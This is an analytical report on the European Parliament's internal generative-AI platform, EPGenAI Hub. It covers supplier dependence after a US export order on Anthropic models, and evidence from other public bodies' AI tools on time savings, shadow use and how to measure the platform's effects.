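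Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Mythos, the model family that prompted the order, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, which makes it useful to attackers as well as defenders. A less powerful version that Anthropic had released more widely also went offline. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version.

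Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) suggests that American organisations lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic had no quick way to separate users by nationality. The article is dated 27 June, four days before the general return, so some American organisations got the model back first.

The order probably had no direct effect on EPGenAI Hub. There is no reported evidence that it covered Claude Sonnet, and accounts from 20 and 21 July, less than three weeks after the order ended, list that model on the platform. Sonnet is one of Anthropic's mid-range models, and the government was concerned about unusual hacking ability. Parliament's local models would have kept working in any case.

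The episode shows that the US government can cut European users off from an American model within days, even if it has no dispute with the EU and the supplier doesn't want it to. Parliament's contract with Anthropic or Amazon could not prevent that. Most such contracts excuse a supplier that has to obey its government, so Parliament might not get compensation.

Whether Sonnet is at risk in future depends on how the US government chooses which models to restrict. If it restricts only the strongest models at the time, Sonnet should be safe, because Anthropic will always have a stronger model. If it restricts any model above a fixed level of hacking ability, a future Sonnet could well cross that level, since mid-range models tend to catch up with older top models within a year or two. Parliament would then lose access to new versions first, and perhaps later to the version it was using.

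The order lasted 19 days. An interruption that long would be a nuisance for most offices using Sonnet to summarise public documents, but it could be more serious for a committee that relied on one model to handle 3,000 amendments, with a vote the following week.

### ENISA's three-month wait

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited even longer for Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5. The Commission announced on 10 September that the agency could use it, about three months after Anthropic had promised access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) also gives three months, but measured from the model's release to selected partners.

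Constantin reports that the June order cut ENISA off, but the order cannot explain the whole delay, because the models were available again by 1 July and the agency waited about ten more weeks. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) mentions negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, but not what held them up. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the wait was not a general American policy towards the agency.

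This case is a poor guide to what Parliament can expect with Claude Sonnet. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations because of the model's hacking ability, whereas any business can buy Sonnet. The wait is more relevant to future upgrades, because if suppliers release more of their best models to selected partners first, an EU institution may have to rely on older ones for months, even with a contract and a willing supplier.

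A three-month delay hardly matters for drafting speeches and summarising proposals, but it matters much more to an agency that has to find security holes before attackers do.

### European models or the strongest ones?

The main argument for European models is that no foreign government can easily order a European supplier to stop serving Parliament. This applies particularly to external models, because the supplier controls both the servers and permission to use the model. Using Mistral on European servers would remove most of the risk revealed by the June order and reduce exposure to American demands for data. The argument is much weaker for local models, because Parliament already controls its copy. Replacing GPT-OSS with Mistral Small on the same machine would make little difference to whether the platform keeps working.

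Relying on a European company also carries risks. Mistral has kept some of its stronger models closed, and it could do the same with the next Mistral Small. The Dutch company ASML has been its largest shareholder since 2025, but American investors also own stakes. The Commission's framework rightly treats the risk of a foreign takeover as part of sovereignty.

Supporters also argue that public institutions should use their spending to build up European suppliers. Scaleway's chief executive claims that about 68 cents of every euro spent with the company go back into the European economy, compared with about 20 cents for large international cloud companies. Scaleway has an interest in that comparison, and even if it is right, Parliament spends too little on its chatbot for the difference to matter much. Spending the $25 a day estimated earlier for 2,100 users at Mistral's prices would put about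 $12 more a day into the European economy. Parliament's example might influence other public buyers, which would matter more than its own spending.

The case for using the strongest models, wherever they come from, is their quality. In dialogue games run by Hakimov and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 scored about 60% as high as GPT-5.4 in English and only 13% as high in Maltese. An MEP's office working in Maltese would need a good reason to accept the weaker model.

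European models do better when adapted to a particular job, as the fine-tuned EuroLLM did in translation. Parliament might serve users better with a European model for translation and a stronger American one for complicated questions about public documents than with one model for everything.

Removing the American models could also backfire. If parliamentary assistants went back to using ChatGPT in a browser, Parliament would be as dependent on OpenAI as before, and its use of American models might even increase.

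Parliament's dependence rests largely on how easily it could do without the external models. DG ITEC could test this with little effort by switching off ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet for a few days outside a plenary week, with notice, and recording which tasks people could not finish. If the local models could handle nearly everything, another export order would pose little risk to Parliament. If they failed at sorting amendments or working in Irish, DG ITEC would know what kind of European replacement to look for in the Commission's contracts.

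## What happened when other public bodies gave their staff AI tools?

When public bodies gave their staff AI tools, many signed up, and most of those surveyed said the tools saved them time. There is much less evidence that their work improved. No study found by early December 2026 measured whether an official tool reduced staff use of public chatbots, which is Parliament's main goal for EPGenAI Hub.

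### The Commission's GPT@EC

GPT@EC is the closest parallel because it also offers local and external models to people who work on EU laws. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science department, launched a prototype of GPT@EC's forerunner, GPT@JRC, in mid-2023. In *The Proof Is in the Eating* (2025), De Longueville, Sanchez and colleagues, who all worked for the JRC, describe how GPT@JRC developed.

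GPT@JRC ran open models on the JRC's own GPUs and commercial models in European clouds, under contracts that barred the suppliers from storing the data or using it for anything else. Staff could enter internal material up to the level "Sensitive non-classified", and the JRC designed the system to keep material at that level out of the cloud.

Parliament could build the same rule into its platform. The rule would stop an assistant who marks a draft as sensitive and then picks Claude Sonnet by mistake. It probably wouldn't help if the assistant forgot to mark the draft, unless the software also examined the text.

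The prototype had just over 500 users, all from the JRC. After the JRC opened it to other Commission departments and EU institutions, the number passed 12,000 by November 2024. More than half of the JRC's roughly 3,000 staff had joined. These figures count everyone who registered, including anyone who later stopped using the tool.

The registration form asked people what they wanted to use the tool for. Common answers included improving a text, learning about a subject and writing computer code. The JRC used two open models, Llama 3 and a version of Mistral 7B, to sort the answers into seven categories. Staff checked the results by hand and corrected 362 entries, or 6.6% of the total.

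That is one of the few error rates from real office work in an EU institution, and it involves two of the model families on Parliament's list. At that rate, a model sorting 3,000 amendments by subject would misfile about 200. Newer models should do better, but amendments are harder to sort than one-line answers on a form.

The JRC's attempt to measure the benefits was less successful. In April 2024 it asked users about the tool's performance and its effect on their daily productivity. It got 560 valid responses, a response rate of 10.2%, so it must have asked about 5,500 people. De Longueville and colleagues left the results out of their paper because so few people had replied. Even very positive answers could have been misleading, because the 90% who didn't reply might have tried the tool once and given up.

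Another JRC paper, by Fernandez Machado, Amaral-Garcia and Duch Brown, does report benefits. People used GPT@JRC mainly to improve texts and to learn, and they reported gains in productivity and quality, though older users may have gained less. These gains are also based on users' own impressions.

The Commission launched GPT@EC in October 2024. The Commission's *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool GPT@EC* (2024) describes a choice of models suited to different tasks and levels of sensitivity. Other EU bodies have since joined, including EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lets its staff use the tool for all their work, including investigations and enforcement, but they must review the output and may not leave decisions about individuals to it.

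Searches up to early December 2026 found no figure for how many people use GPT@EC. The Commission should be able to produce one easily, since it counts the tokens each user sends and receives for billing. It could publish weekly totals for each department without anyone reading a prompt.

Two people have requested documents to get such information. In *GPT@EC*, Haeck (2025) asked the Commission for staff guidelines, usage statistics and contracts. The Commission released a user manual, contracts and many guides to writing prompts, such as "7 Ingredients for a good prompt". It also released a presentation called "AI Survey 2025", which suggests that it had surveyed people about AI, though it is unclear from the title whether the survey covered GPT@EC.

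In June 2026 Zorloni (2026) asked the Commission for measures of the tool's success, the share of staff using it and reports of any incidents. The Commission sent 18 files. The request's public page names nine of them, mostly contracts and order forms, and none appears from its title to be an evaluation or an incident report. The Commission may have such documents, but it has not made them easy to find.

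On 26 October 2026, a group of nine outside advisers, chaired by former Commission Secretary-General Catherine Day, advised the Commission on its use of AI. They argued that efficiency depends on changing how people work and training them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). They proposed an AI officer for every department and test areas in two or three departments, where some AI tools for internal work would be exempt from the usual purchasing and compliance timetables.

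This advice came two years after the Commission launched GPT@EC, which suggests that giving staff a chatbot had not been enough. The advisers also thought the Commission's culture punished failed experiments more than inaction. Parliament has a similar problem with a tool that could embarrass it in public. The Commission has not yet adopted the advice, which feeds into a final report due by the end of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Large-scale review*.

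### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2024, the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, looked into the Commission's use of AI. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman asks European Commission about artificial intelligence use in decision making* reports that the inquiry covered the use of AI to analyse feedback from the public, find possible breaches of competition law, and handle complaints.

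The European Ombudsman's strategic initiative collected information on how the Commission decides on and uses AI. It ran from 15 March to 6 December 2024, starting seven months before the launch of GPT@EC, and did not test that tool. The Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative* welcomed the Commission's decision to publish its approach and encouraged it to think further about transparency and involving the public.

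The European Ombudsman suggested in *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI* (2024) that every AI system supporting the Commission's decisions should give accurate results, let the Commission explain its reasons and stay under effective human control. This is the most useful of the suggestions for Parliament because it also covers systems that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. By this standard, Parliament would need to know how often EPGenAI Hub's summaries are wrong, even though summarising is not a high-risk use.

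In October 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, returned to the subject in *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026), asking for more accountability and transparency in the use of AI by outside experts who evaluate projects for EU funding. An institution can log how people use its own AI tool, but it has to rely on outside experts to report how they use theirs. Parliament has the same problem with MEPs who use a chatbot on a private phone.

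### The US Congress and Italy's Chamber of Deputies

The US House of Representatives first restricted commercial assistants and later adopted one. In June 2023 its administration allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, for research and evaluation, with privacy settings switched on and no sensitive data. In March 2024 it barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because House data could reach cloud services the House had not approved.

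In September 2025 House leaders announced a Copilot pilot for members and staff, with up to 6,000 licences and stronger data protection than in the consumer version. Copilot works inside email and office programs, so users don't have to copy documents into a separate website. Parliament switched off similar features in February 2026 because it couldn't tell where they sent data. The House's change of mind suggests a suitable contract can settle that worry, at least for an American legislature buying from an American company.

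The Senate approved ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Copilot for official work in March 2026. Aides may use them for tasks such as editing documents, summarising information and preparing briefings. Senators and House members run their own offices, so those offices make many of the detailed decisions about AI.

As of early December 2026, we had found no evaluation of use or results from either chamber. Congress's experience is therefore better evidence of what a legislature may be willing to allow than of whether the tools help. Congress also doesn't face Parliament's problem of depending on foreign suppliers.

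Italy's Chamber of Deputies took a different approach and had separate tools built for separate jobs. In July 2025 it presented three:

- Norma helps the Chamber's research staff prepare material on legislation.
- MSE helps deputies and their staff draft amendments.
- DepuChat answers questions from the public about deputies and their work.

MSE is the most relevant to Parliament because it openly uses AI to draft amendments, the practice that committee chairs in Brussels complained about. The Chamber treats AI drafting as a service to members, so it can try to make the drafts reliable. A tool that only drafts amendments is also easier to test than a general chatbot. Lawyers can give it 200 old bills with instructions for changing them, then check whether each amendment refers to the right article and uses the law's own definitions. No such test could cover everything people might type into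 EPGenAI Hub.

A narrow tool can't help with a speech or a letter, though, so a deputy's assistant may still use ChatGPT for those.

An Italian Senate dossier has a chapter on the Chamber's experience, but the Chamber's own technology department wrote that chapter. By early December 2026, no independent test of MSE had been found, nor any count of how many tabled amendments came from it. That count would be particularly useful to Parliament because it would show whether members want an official drafting tool.

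### What UK civil servants gained from Copilot

The largest government trial gave Copilot to 20,000 UK civil servants in 12 organisations from September to December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to about 13 working days a year, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. Most (82%) said they would not want to go back to working without it.

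Time savings varied a lot by job. People in project delivery reported saving more than 35 minutes a day and tax staff 11, according to Microsoft's *AI data drop what happens when you give 20000 people Copilot*. Parliament should therefore expect different results for translators, lawyers and MEPs' assistants, and an average for the whole institution would hide those differences.

Even Microsoft, which sells Copilot, calls the trial a "user perception study". The 20,000 participants estimated the 26 minutes themselves, and nobody timed them at work. The trial also doesn't show what they did with any time they saved.

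A smaller trial at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, published in August 2025, went further by observing some people doing set tasks with and without Copilot and having the results assessed, as well as asking users to keep diaries. The department gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, mostly to volunteers.

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
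| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in a spreadsheet | Slower | Worse |

The spreadsheet result is the most revealing because users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, although 72% of users were satisfied. Few people did the observed tasks, and Copilot has improved since 2024, so the individual results may not hold now. The gap between what people reported and what observers saw is more likely to matter for Parliament.

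For Parliament's platform, the results for summaries and emails are encouraging, because both resemble much of the daily work in an MEP's office.

In a newer European Central Bank survey of people in 11 euro area countries, workers who use AI reported saving a median of three hours a week (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). The share of workers using it rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The time saved is close to the UK civil servants' figure, but both are self-reported, so their agreement does little to confirm either.

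### Why reported savings can differ from measured output

To estimate how much time AI saved, people have to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and they are often wrong. In an experiment published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025 and today's are much better at programming, but the experiment is still a good reason not to trust people's estimates of their own speed.

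Testing a tool on volunteers can also make it look better than it is. People who ask for a licence tend to be interested in AI, and those who find the tool useless may not answer the survey.

A third difficulty is that time saved by one person may cost someone else time. For an institution, the calculation is:

net time saved = time users save on the task − time they spend checking − time others spend correcting errors

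A user survey can measure the time saved and perhaps the time spent checking, but not the time spent on corrections, because the people who make them work in another department. The MEP's office might report that the chatbot had saved it an afternoon, even though Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove the chatbot's wrong legal advice. If one lawyer worked on it for two eight-hour days, that is 960 minutes, or about as much as 37 users would save in a day at 26 minutes each.

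Output is easier to measure when people repeat the same task. De Longueville and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service workers by 14% on average, and by 34% for the least experienced. A company can count how many customer problems a worker solves in an hour. Parliament can't measure an MEP's office that way, because tabling twice as many amendments doesn't necessarily do twice as much good.

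However, beginners might also gain more than experienced staff at the Parliament. New parliamentary assistants have to learn the format of an amendment, the procedure and the vocabulary of their field all at once. They would probably gain more from a model than someone who has followed fisheries law for 15 years, but they are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Do people stop using unapproved tools?

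*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many staff don't use the AI tools they are given. It draws on 31 interviews held between March and November 2025 in eight European administrations, including the Commission's IT department.

Staff switched between official and commercial tools depending on convenience and the task. Several found the internal tools less capable, and a policy officer described a gap between commercial products and the tools available at work. A data scientist suspected that "grey area use" of commercial tools was "very significant".

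The administrations' caution had contributed to this. To reduce the risk, they restricted what their own tools could do or what data people could enter. That made the tools less attractive, so some staff preferred commercial ones, over which the administrations had no control.

The study supports the worry that a platform with only weaker local models would drive people back to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Nobody counted visits to public chatbots before and after an official tool arrived, and the interviewees had experience with AI projects, so they were probably keener users than most of their colleagues. The quotations are anonymous, so the complaints may not be about GPT@EC.

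Some of this behaviour, usually called "shadow use", was also more careful than the term suggests. Where there were no clear rules, people often made their own and kept to low-risk tasks, such as using ChatGPT to find a better word for a speech, which doesn't leak any information.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the use of online generative artificial intelligence tools* make the same distinction, allowing staff to enter only information that is already public, and no personal data, into a public chatbot. An official with access to GPT@EC can therefore still use ChatGPT for some work without breaking the rules. The suspected ChatGPT link in a Commission reply, which led to the ICCL's complaint, does not by itself prove that anyone entered confidential text.

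A fall in total use of public chatbots would therefore be a poor measure of the platform's success, because Parliament needs to know whether staff have stopped putting confidential text into them. That is much harder to find out, since network records can show that someone opened ChatGPT, but usually not what they typed. Parliament could ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had pasted an unpublished draft into a public chatbot during the past month. Some would not admit it, but if Parliament asked the same question before and after the launch, the change in answers might still be informative.

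Some evidence suggests that privacy attracts users. The JRC's team found that GPT@JRC's users appreciated its data protection, and the team believed this had helped the tool spread. An MEP's assistant who would never put a compromise text into ChatGPT may welcome a local model. For that person, the platform would add a new use of AI, with some new errors to check, rather than replace an unapproved tool.

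The US Congress has largely avoided a gap in quality between official and commercial tools by approving commercial products. Staff have less reason to use other tools if the official one is ChatGPT, but their text then goes to an outside company, which MEPs had asked Parliament's administration to prevent.

### How this compares with the guidelines for parliaments

Two international organisations published guidelines on AI for parliaments in 2024. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, made 40 recommendations in July, on subjects including ethics, privacy, oversight, system design and training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, to which most national parliaments belong, followed in December. Both organisations advise parliaments to keep people in charge of decisions, assess the risks, train users and continue monitoring a system after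 they introduce it.

The bodies described here have done best on protecting data and keeping people responsible for the results. GPT@JRC kept sensitive material on its own machines, and the EDPS requires staff to check what they use. Training is also common. The Commission, for example, has many prompting guides.

Public bodies have done worst on monitoring, judging by what they have published. The UK trials produced proper reports, but the Commission's published material says little about the results of GPT@EC, and the two American chambers and the Italian one seem to have published no evaluations.

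The Inter-Parliamentary Union also advises parliaments to start with small, low-risk pilots. Italy's separate tools fit this advice better than a general chatbot, because the Chamber can improve or withdraw one without affecting the others. EPGenAI Hub would let thousands of people use AI for almost anything from the first day. Parliament could still follow the advice by opening it to a few committees first, which would also make its effects much easier to measure.

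### What would Parliament have to publish?

To allow a fair comparison with these cases, Parliament would have to publish at least five things:

- **Active users.** The number of people who use the platform each week, separately for MEPs, assistants, political group staff and officials. Registrations alone would repeat the weakness of the JRC's figures.
- **Use of each model.** The share of prompts that go to local and external models, and how often users switch from one to the other.
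- **Confidential text in public chatbots.** The results of the same anonymous survey before and after launch, with the response rate.
- **Time and quality.** The results of set tasks, such as summarising a proposal or drafting an amendment, done with and without the platform. The people who mark them should not know which are which, and the tasks should cover several languages.
- **Work for others.** The hours that lawyers and translators spend on amendments, and the number of references to laws that do not exist.

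Parliament could collect the first two from ordinary logs without reading any prompts. Comparing time and quality would take more work, but even a trial with 60 assistants for a few hours each would give better evidence than the survey of 20,000 British civil servants, if Parliament decided at random who used the platform for which task.

Counting invented laws would need a larger sample because they are rare. A common rule of thumb for the number of references to check in each group is:

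*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' error rates and *d* is the difference between those rates. With this many references, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the platform cut the share of invented references from 1% to 0.5%, *p* would be 0.0075 and *d* would be 0.005, so Parliament would have to check about 4,800 references from before the launch and as many from after it. In practice it would need more, because one careless office can produce many of the errors.

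Counting the invented laws cited in amendments is feasible, since a single large file can attract thousands of amendments and software can look up most of the law numbers in EUR-Lex. Tabled amendments are public, so researchers or journalists could do the count without Parliament's help. They could see whether invented laws became rarer after the platform opened, though not which amendments came from it.

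The surveys and data on staff hours are more urgent, because only Parliament can collect them and it needs figures from before the launch. It still has time to collect these if the platform has not yet opened. Opening the platform to a randomly chosen third of offices first would help even more, because Parliament could measure the platform's effect by comparing those offices with the rest until everyone has access.
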